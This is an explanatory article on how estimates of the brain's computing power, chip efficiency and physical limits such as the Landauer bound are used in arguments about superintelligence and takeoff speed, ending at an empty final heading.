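# Physical limits of computation in arguments about superintelligence and takeoff speed

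## How brains, chips and physical limits are compared

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics set on how fast a machine can process information, how much it can store, and how little energy it can use. Physicists and engineers study them to learn how far computers can improve. Since the 1990s, writers on the future of artificial intelligence have also used them to judge how far and how soon machine minds could surpass human ones.

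Two arguments rest on these comparisons. The first is that the brain is a physical system of modest size that runs on about 20 watts, and physics allows computers that are far faster and more efficient. The ceiling on intelligence, the highest capability that a limit allows, would then be far above human level, leaving room for superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

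The other argument is about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can build better AI systems, which can build better ones in turn. How far this loop can run depends on the headroom, the factor by which a brain, a chip or a program falls short of a stated limit. With a lot of headroom, takeoff could be quick. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He predicted that superintelligence would become feasible soon after AI reached human level, and added that faster processors alone, without better software, would produce a mind that thinks at several times human speed.

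Either argument needs a figure for the brain, a figure for current chips and a figure for the limit, all in the same unit.

### The brain's computing power

Researchers mostly estimate the brain's computing power in one of two ways. One is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, work out how much computation that job requires, and scale up to the whole brain. The other is to count the signals between nerve cells and assign a number of arithmetic operations to each.

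The best-known estimate by scaling up comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

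Moravec's multiplication is right, but the factor for scaling from the retina to the brain is uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found that the brain is 4,000 to 100,000 times the size of the retina, depending on whose measurements are used, and that scaling by nerve cells or by connections gives different factors again. Applied to Moravec's billion instructions per second for the retina, these factors give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec himself recalls an earlier estimate, scaled by the number of nerve cells, that was ten times lower.

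Moravec used chess to check the estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. At chess, Deep Blue therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured what share of his brain Kasparov could use, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

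Moravec used the estimate to predict when machines with human-like performance would arrive. He reasoned that they would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. On that trend, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Some engineers expected chip progress to end soon. Moravec replied that their predecessors had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured 3 micrometers, and that the industry had then solved the problems one by one with methods that already existed in laboratories. He also expected growth to continue past human level. He thought single-molecule switches might one day pack a billion times more circuitry into a given volume, but that humanlike robots would arrive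 without needing them.

The hardware forecast has held up fairly well. In 2020, Carlsmith listed a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second for around $10,000, which was ten times Moravec's target price, though the decade was just beginning. But Moravec did not equate hardware with intelligence. In another article, *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

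Bostrom's range ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower end is Moravec's estimate, so it adds no independent support. Bostrom got the upper end by counting signals across 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with 5,000 connections (synapses) that carry 100 signals per second of about 5 bits each. He regarded the result as close to a maximum because the brain seems to use many cells to do the work of one.

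Carlsmith also counted signals, using newer data. He measured computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications) a machine performs per second. He concluded that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain at its tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

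Carlsmith's main range spans four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because it is the product of three uncertain estimates. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Each receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100. Imitating each signal might take 1 FLOP, or 100 if the chemistry of the synapse and its role in learning matter more. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

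Researchers also disagree about how much of a nerve cell's behavior matters for thought, and better counting of these inputs would not settle that. Computing from moment to moment whether each of 10¹¹ nerve cells fires would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s if each cell were modeled as a very simple unit like those in today's artificial neural networks. It would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with a standard biophysical model of the cell membrane, and about 10²¹ with one network that was trained to reproduce a single cortical cell in detail. Some neuroscientists start from the simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Neither group has a working brain model to prove its case. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet as of 2020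 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Carlsmith's figures are estimates of how much computing would be *enough*, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. A more efficient program might need much less. He also assumed that memory and communication would keep up with the arithmetic, but in a real machine they may not.

### The Landauer limit

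The physical limit that comes up most often in this debate concerns energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer which erases one bit (a single 0 or 1) must give off at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The limit is nearly the same at the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin.

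The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). So the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another part of the computer, the machine has only moved the bit. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, which nobody can track, it has become heat.

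Converting bit erasures into arithmetic operations requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) considered 8-bit numbers. A FLOP takes two of these as input and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. They rounded the total to ten bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

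Ten bit erasures per FLOP is a generous assumption. Carlsmith cites work on existing circuit designs for multiplication, the most efficient of which erases about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers. With that design, even erasing each bit at the minimum possible energy would allow only about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule. Reaching 3 × 10¹⁹ would therefore require large improvements in circuit design as well as in the energy efficiency of the switches.

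The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Three different input pairs produce a 0, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered, and there is no minimum amount of heat it must produce. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely with operations that lose no information. One way is to use a gate that passes two inputs through unchanged and flips a third only when both are 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because those two are still available.

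The Landauer limit does not cap the efficiency of reversible computing. In principle, a reversible computer can recover the energy that drives each step. In practice it still loses some energy, because real devices make errors, and Lloyd points out that erasing each faulty bit dissipates at least kT ln 2.

Lloyd also derived a far higher bound, on speed. Energy limits how fast any system can change from one distinguishable state to another, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This bound is of little practical use, because a computer that reached it would have to turn all its matter into energy, at around a billion degrees, and would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, roughly the output of the sun, to correct its errors.

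### One scale in FLOP per joule

Brains, chips and the Landauer limit can be compared by energy efficiency. The brain's figure is Carlsmith's estimates divided by the 20 watts the brain uses. It describes a hypothetical computer that does the brain's work on the same power, and does not imply that nerve cells perform floating-point arithmetic.

For chips, Davidson and colleagues used a figure of about 10¹³ FLOP per joule in early 2025. A leading chip of late 2026 is NVIDIA's Rubin, which NVIDIA says cloud providers are already running. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips has a peak speed of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format suited to running trained AI models. That is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule for the whole site. The efficiency drops to 7 × 10¹² for 8-bit numbers, which are used in training, and to 1.6 × 10¹² for 16-bit numbers. These are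 peak figures, and actual workloads get less.

| System | FLOP per joule | Headroom to the Landauer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, if 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough | 5 × 10¹¹ | 60 million |
| Brain, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000 |
| Brain, if it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,000 |
| Rubin site, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 4 million |
| Rubin site, 4-bit | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.5 million |
| Landauer limit, ten erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

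Whether chips are already as efficient as the brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is used. At 4-bit precision, Rubin is 40 times as efficient as the brain on the lowest estimate, but the brain is 2.5 times as efficient as Rubin on the central estimate and 250 times as efficient on the highest. Moravec's estimate implies 5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the brain, which Rubin slightly exceeds even at 8-bit precision. Nobody knows which precision makes the comparison fair. A single Rubin chip has far less memory than the brain on Moravec's estimate that synapses store about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take more than 300 of the chips to hold.

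These choices have much less effect on the distance to the Landauer figure, which is a factor of thousands even where the brain looks best and of millions for chips. A 4-bit operation erases fewer bits, so its own limit is about twice as high and the headroom is nearer 3 million. Only Carlsmith's outer bound of 10²¹ FLOP/s would place the brain at the limit, but that bound can't be used to test how close the brain is, because it was calculated by applying the Landauer limit to the brain's 20 watts.

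### Three kinds of limit

Some limits come from physics and apply to machines of any design. No machine can exceed Lloyd's bound on speed or erase a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy. There is no guarantee that anyone can get close to these limits, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach them.

A narrower limit applies to conventional computing, which erases bits and dissipates the energy of its signals, as today's chips and the brain both do. This limit is at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, and it may be a good deal lower because moving signals takes energy beyond what erasing bits requires. Researchers dispute how close the brain already is to the limit.

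Progress may also be limited by what people can build and pay for. Bostrom, though optimistic, thought that the trend in processor speed would stop being a reliable guide long before computers reached absolute physical limits. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress well before those limits. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that the current way of making chips has room for about a 200-fold improvement. From their starting point of 10¹³ FLOP per joule, that would give 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. This is 40 times the central estimate for the brain but still short of the Landauer figure by a factor of 15,000, a gap that only a different technology could close.

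## The argument that the ceiling lies far above human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom went beyond counting operations and listed the ways in which computer hardware outperforms nerve tissue. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. His argument has three steps:

1. Machines can have parts that are much faster, more numerous and more reliable than those of a brain.
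2. These advantages would allow a machine to think better than a human.
3. Minds far above human level are therefore possible.

Most of the hardware comparisons are sound, although a single machine can't maximize every advantage at once. The claim that better hardware would produce better thinking is harder to defend.

### Bostrom's hardware comparisons

The largest gap is in speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times as fast. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve only about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to run many steps in parallel. Many useful algorithms can't be divided up this way. Bostrom thought a mind that combined the brain's parallel pattern recognition with a computer's fast sequential calculation would do many tasks far more efficiently.

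Signals also travel faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibers carry them at about 120 meters per second, and light in an optical link travels 2.5 million times as fast. The skull and the body's energy supply limit the brain's size, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a machine needs fewer redundant parts to correct for noise. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and decline after a few decades.

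Memory is the least certain item on the list. People can hold only four or five things in mind at once, and a machine could presumably hold more, though Bostrom concedes that human working memory and computer memory are not directly comparable. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell multiplies 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each and gets a figure a million times higher, close to Moravec's estimate. The gap may arise because the lower figure covers only what people remember, while the higher one covers everything their synapses could hold. If the higher figure is right, the brain still has more memory than any single AI chip.

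### Speed against size

Bostrom illustrates the value of fast signals by calculating how large a mind could be if any two of its parts had to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal covers 1.2 meters in that time, so a spherical brain could be at most 0.6 meters across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic meters. For an electronic system he gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters, about the size of a dwarf planet. That figure is consistent with signals traveling at 0.7 times the speed of light, which would cover 2,100 kilometers in 10 milliseconds and allow a sphere 1,050 kilometers across.

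A brain of 0.11 cubic meters would be about a hundred times the size of ours, so signal delay is not the main reason human brains are small.

A planet-sized mind would have to think slowly because signals take time to cross it. In a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that physics allows a brain to compute a million times as fast as a human one without being smaller or colder and without reversible computing. A human mind running at that speed would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. If a mind the size of a dwarf planet ran that fast, a signal's 10-millisecond round trip would feel like nearly three hours.

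The trade-off is simple to write down. If signals travel at speed v, the mind runs s times as fast as a human one, and a round trip may take a time t as the mind experiences it, then the largest possible diameter is

D = vt / 2s

With Bostrom's figure of 10 milliseconds and signals traveling at 0.7 of light speed, a millionfold speed-up allows a machine about one meter across. Yudkowsky's claim fits within this limit, since he was describing something the size of a brain. But adding Bostrom's eighteen orders of magnitude in size to Yudkowsky's six in speed does not give the headroom of a single mind. A planet-sized machine could hold an enormous number of fast minds, but messages between them would take a long time relative to the speed of their thinking.

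### From switching speed to thinking speed

Yudkowsky's more recent version of the speed argument estimates a smaller advantage for machines. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times per second at best. The ratio is at least ten million. They argue that even if a machine needs 1,000 switches in sequence to do the work of one nerve signal, it would still be 10,000 times faster.

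In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a lower bound on what is physically possible, not as a prediction of how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. The 1,000 switches cover only passing on a signal, not determining whether the neuron fires. There is no agreed figure for the latter, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in a row. They also admit that the simplest version of such a machine, with its rules wired in permanently, could not learn.

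Counting only the steps that must happen in sequence is a reasonable way to estimate a top speed, because work done in parallel takes no extra time if there are enough circuits. But those circuits need space, memory and power, and Cannell's objection starts from these requirements.

Cannell argues that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. He calculates that even at the very low voltage of nerve cells, electronic switches could run about a thousand times faster than neurons do. But he estimates that a machine built like the brain, with its memory and processing in the same place, would use about 10 watts at 1 kilohertz, the top firing rate of neurons. (He puts the brain's own power at 10 watts instead of the usual 20.) Power rises in proportion to speed, so the same machine would need 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. With only 10 watts, a designer has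 to choose between a huge, slow memory and a tiny, fast one. Cannell thinks the huge, slow memory is better for a mind, because a mind that learns has to store at least what it has experienced.

This explains well why a 10-watt brain is slow, but it is a much weaker objection to fast machines, which can use far more power and don't have to fit inside a skull. If power rises only in proportion to speed, a thought takes the same amount of energy at any speed. A mind thinking a million times faster than a person would then use 10 megawatts, the same as a million human-speed minds doing the same amount of thinking. A 100-megawatt site like NVIDIA's could power ten such minds, if anyone could build hardware as efficient as the brain.

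Heat is a more serious problem. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. That temperature assumes that the machine loses heat only by radiating it, whereas blood cools the brain and air or liquid cools chips. Still, nobody knows how to remove 10 megawatts from something the size of a head. A larger machine would be easier to cool, and fast signals allow one. Cannell's power figures and the formula for size together give a rough idea of what each speed would require:

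| Speed relative to the brain | Largest diameter | Power of a brain-like machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 km | 10 W |
| 1,000 | 1 km | 10 kW |
| 10,000 | 100 m | 100 kW |
| 1,000,000 | 1 m | 10 MW |

The power figures are for a machine as compact as the brain, and longer wires would add to them. Even so, a machine 10,000 times as fast as the brain could be the size of a large building and need only a thousandth of the Rubin site's power, not counting the extra wiring, so neither signal delay nor power rules out Yudkowsky and Soares's figure. A millionfold speed-up is much harder, because the machine would have to shed 10 megawatts of heat from a space a meter wide. Yudkowsky thinks the power could be far lower, but that depends on how much energy the brain wastes, which he and Cannell disagree about.

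Unlike this brain-like machine, a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) keeps its processing circuits apart from most of its memory. To run a brain-sized network, it would have to fetch the strength of every connection from memory at every step. Cannell estimates that moving this data would take about 3,000 joules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second. In the brain, the connection strengths stay in place and only the neurons' signals travel, which is about 10,000 times less data.

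A 2021 GPU could do arithmetic about as fast as Cannell thinks the brain does, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory, so storing a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, each at roughly human speed, because each connection strength, once fetched from memory, can be used for every copy. On this kind of hardware, a fast clock is mostly used to simulate a large circuit piece by piece, and the extra computing power yields more copies rather than faster ones.

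In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil estimated how fast a language model can write on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A typical large model needs about 200 of these multiplications in a row for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles, and the model must finish it before starting the next, so it writes about 50 tokens per second.

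Specialized hardware can do much better than that. In the discussion under Erdil's article, a chip engineer proposed giving every connection in a model its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as NVIDIA's H100 chip has. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ of them would be over a kilometer wide. If a signal had to cross the chip at every step, the chip could take only about 300,000 steps per second, 300 times the brain's top rate. In response, the engineer suggested spreading the circuits over thousands of chips connected by optical links, so that most signals would travel only a short distance.

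Measured speeds are already well above 50 tokens per second. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, cites a test in which hardware from the chip company Cerebras ran a Llama model with 70 billion connections at 1,500 tokens, or about 1,100 words, per second. For human thinking speed, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 10 words per second, Cannell uses 5 for how fast people take in language, and Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports 10 bits per second, which is about one word. By these estimates, the Llama model produced words 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks.

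That is far short of ten million, and it probably overstates the machine's advantage. The Llama model has about 3,000 times fewer connections than the brain has synapses, and small models are easier to run fast, as Cannell's trade-off implies. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies can also serve a model faster if customers pay more per token. Words per second is also a poor measure of thought. Erdil points out that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, while a model writing 50 tokens per second was only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist. The advantage has tended to be smaller on harder tasks. A fairer test would compare how long a person and a machine take to do the same work equally well.

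Branwen expects models to get much faster. The possible improvements he lists include smaller models, chips with a single model wired into them, higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and programming languages that let a model write the same program in fewer tokens. He would not be surprised if together they cut a 1.5-second programming task to 10 milliseconds, a further factor of 150. Combined with the speeds already measured, that would exceed Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000. But this is a guess, and several of the improvements make the model or the task smaller, which may not be possible for harder thinking.

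### From hardware to better thinking

More computing power clearly allows for faster, larger and more numerous minds, but it is much less clear that it allows for better ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes his distinction between a mind that does what humans do but faster, a group of minds that achieves more by working together, and a mind that can do intellectual work no human can do in practice, which he calls quality superintelligence.

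Copying is the easiest advantage to get. Training a human takes two or three decades, while a computer program can be copied with everything it has learned. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their knowledge every hour. The capacity to run copies is growing fast. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year.

But extra copies help only with work that they can share. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If n processors can share a fraction f of a task, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the task gets faster by a factor of

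1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a task can be divided among processors, adding more of them can make it at most ten times faster. Faster processors speed up the whole task, which is why Yudkowsky and Bostrom emphasize serial speed. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that does a billion sequential steps per second could reach general intelligence with fewer total operations than the brain uses. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell replies that a purely serial processor wastes nearly all of a modern chip, and that the most capable AI systems are highly parallel. He is right about how these systems work, but his objection doesn't refute Bostrom's suggestion, because a parallel network can pass step-by-step calculations to an ordinary program.

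Speed does not automatically improve the quality of thought. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would probably still not learn calculus. But speed can lead to skill where a machine can practice quickly. Cannell estimates that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, learned from about 400,000 games, ten times as many as a professional plays in ten years of training. AlphaGo's wins show that human play was not the ceiling in Go. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly with little computation, and there is no such simulator for most of science or politics. Cannell adds that Go is so simple that a network as large as the brain would be wasted on it.

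Bostrom answers by comparing humans with other apes. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains and wired somewhat differently, yet only humans have writing, science and spacecraft. He argues that if such small changes made so much difference, the far larger changes possible in machines will probably matter even more. Sotala adds that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. He suggests that extra parallel processing power could work like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh more things at once.

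The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a modest physical change in the brain can accompany an enormous change in what a species achieves, but the cause is less clear. Brain size and wiring changed together, and much of the difference between the species is knowledge that people have built up through language over thousands of generations. A person who grew up alone would not invent writing, let alone spacecraft. If language was a threshold that humans crossed once, a further increase in brainpower need not bring another jump of the same kind.

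A larger brain does not always mean a better mind. Cannell puts the elephant's neuron count at about 250 billion, three times the human number. Most of those neurons lie outside the cortex, but long-finned pilot whales have nearly twice as many cortical neurons as humans. Organization clearly matters too. Bostrom suggests that people find seeing easy and mathematics hard because the brain has dedicated circuits for vision and none for mathematics. A machine with dedicated circuits for engineering or programming might see the flaw in a design as easily as people recognize a face. This improvement in quality would come from better design, which more hardware makes feasible but does not supply.

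The better reason to expect a higher ceiling is that the limits on the human brain have little to do with thinking. Bostrom lists the size of the skull, the energy the body can spare, cooling and the time a brain takes to develop. It would be a strange coincidence if these had stopped brain growth just where more or better-organized brainpower no longer helped. But these limits don't show how much a mind would gain from ten or a thousand times more hardware, and a larger brain doesn't guarantee greater intelligence, since the sperm whale's is five times the size of ours.

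## The reply that practical limits bind much sooner

Critics of both arguments accept that the Landauer limit is far off. They reply that the computers people know how to build will stop improving well before reaching it, because moving signals and data takes energy and time that the limit does not include.

### How much energy the brain wastes

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He attributed this to the thousands of ions a neuron must pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fiber before it can fire again. His figure is close to the gap measured in FLOP per joule, which is 600,000 on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The agreement is partly luck, because the gap runs from 6,000 to 60 million across Carlsmith's main range. It also shrinks about fiftyfold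 if each operation erases 512 bits, as in the best existing multiplier design, instead of ten.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) quotes the passage and calls Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth". Cannell's own calculation, in *Brain Efficiency*, begins with the energy needed for a usable bit. At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A conventional switch needs an energy barrier to protect its bit from random heat. With a barrier of 0.02 eV, the switch gives the wrong answer almost half the time, and with 0.1 eV about 1% of the time. Cannell thinks reliable computing takes about 1 eV, fifty times the Landauer limit.

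Sending signals along wires also uses energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometer long, each of which loses the energy of one bit as a signal passes. At 1 eV per segment, a wire uses roughly 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimeter, close to what engineers measure on real chips. The same calculation gives about 1 watt for the brain's nerve fibers, at 10 bits per second each. The synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt, because Cannell counts each signal as an analog multiplication with about 8 bits of precision, which takes around 100,000 charge carriers to average out the noise.

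That makes 1 to 2 watts, against the 10 watts that Cannell thinks the brain uses. He concludes that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the best possible efficiency for its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, and Cannell allows for an improvement of a few orders of magnitude if size is not fixed.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed each step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Holding a bit reliably does take a high energy barrier, but a computer that erases the bit can in principle recover most of that energy and lose only kT ln 2. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A machine can also multiply digitally. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way discards at most 16 bits, for a minimum of 0.32 eV, whereas Cannell's analog multiplication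 takes about 6,000 eV.

The figure of 0.32 eV is very optimistic. It covers only the two inputs, which assumes that the machine gets through all the intermediate steps without erasing anything, and it leaves out the wires. Cannell thinks 8 bits is about the precision at which digital circuits start to beat analog ones once the wires count. The range of possible answers is easier to judge next to what brains and chips use now:

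| One 8-bit operation | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| Erasing the two inputs only | 0.32 |
| Erasing 512 bits at the Landauer limit | 10 |
| Cannell's analog minimum, without wires | 6,000 |
| Brain, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough | 125,000 |
| Rubin site | 900,000 |

So even Cannell's minimum is about 150 times lower than what a Rubin site uses, although some of the site's energy goes to wires and cooling that his figure omits.

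Part of the disagreement was about wording. In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's article, Cannell said he had always meant conventional computing and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He accepts that reversible computers could eventually do better, so his limit can't be the ceiling that physics sets on intelligence. But if reversible computers stay impractical, it could still be the limit that matters for the next few decades.

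In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes explains why the wire figure is doubtful even for ordinary metal wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a bit that can be distinguished from noise. Chips use the same voltage for both, and the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about 500,000 times more energy in their wires than they have to.

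Engineers could avoid this loss by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or by inventing a switch that works at around a millivolt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these ideas, but an IBM group seems to have given up on one of them, and Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon. He also thinks Cannell's figure matches real chips so well by coincidence, because the standard formula for charging a wire gives a loss of similar size at 500 millivolts. If he is right, the match is not evidence of a physical minimum.

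Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, organized a prize contest to check it. He announced four winners, including DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Erdil, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). One contestant calculated the loss in 100 meters of coaxial cable and got about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than the lowest figure Cannell had allowed for a wire. This disproves Cannell's figure as a physical limit, but it doesn't show that chip wires can do much better, because coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip.

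The contest did not decide who was right. Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, gave the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments and ignored arguments about takeoff. But he ended up "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid.

In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a commenter called Habryka pointed out that even if Cannell is right about everything, a superintelligence could be the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power plant could supply 50 million machines that each used 20 watts. Poor efficiency raises the cost of thinking, so how much a machine can think depends on its owners' budget.

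### What today's chip technology has left

How cheap computing can get with known technology is a narrower question, and the best estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in practically all of today's processors. The energy of one operation is the sum of what the transistors lose and what the wires lose:

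E = QN + CLNV²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and Q is the energy each one loses. Each switch also uses energy to charge a wire to a voltage V, where L is the wire's average length and C is its capacitance per meter.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range. A bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N is at least 30. With control circuits and other overhead, it could be 3,000. They put Q between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or roughly 10 to 300 times the Landauer limit, because a reliable transistor needs a higher barrier. They assumed a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

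They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The results centered on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip of the time, achieved 1.4 × 10¹² at 16 bits. If energy per operation rises with the square of the precision, the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10¹⁴, about 200 times the H100's figure. Ho and colleagues read this as a 50% chance that progress stops before a 200-fold gain, and give a range of 50 to 1,000.

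Cannell had estimated that the GPUs of 2021 were 10 to 100 times short of their practical limit, so he roughly agrees with Ho and colleagues about current technology. Davidson and colleagues still used the 200-fold figure in 2025. NVIDIA's numbers for Rubin would leave room for a further improvement of about 180-fold at 16 bits and 235-fold at 4 bits. These figures understate the progress since the H100, because the H100's figure counts only the chip's own power, while Rubin's covers the whole site.

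A chip at this limit would be far more efficient than the brain if Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is right, but only equally efficient if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Uncertainty about how much the brain computes therefore matters far more here than it did for the Landauer limit.

Ho and colleagues excluded optical wiring, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents reversible circuits as a possible way forward as conventional chips fast approach practical limits. But in 2023 Cannell described the field of reversible computing as one researcher and a few students, and the leading AI chips of 2026 are still conventional.

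### Memory and the end of GPU progress

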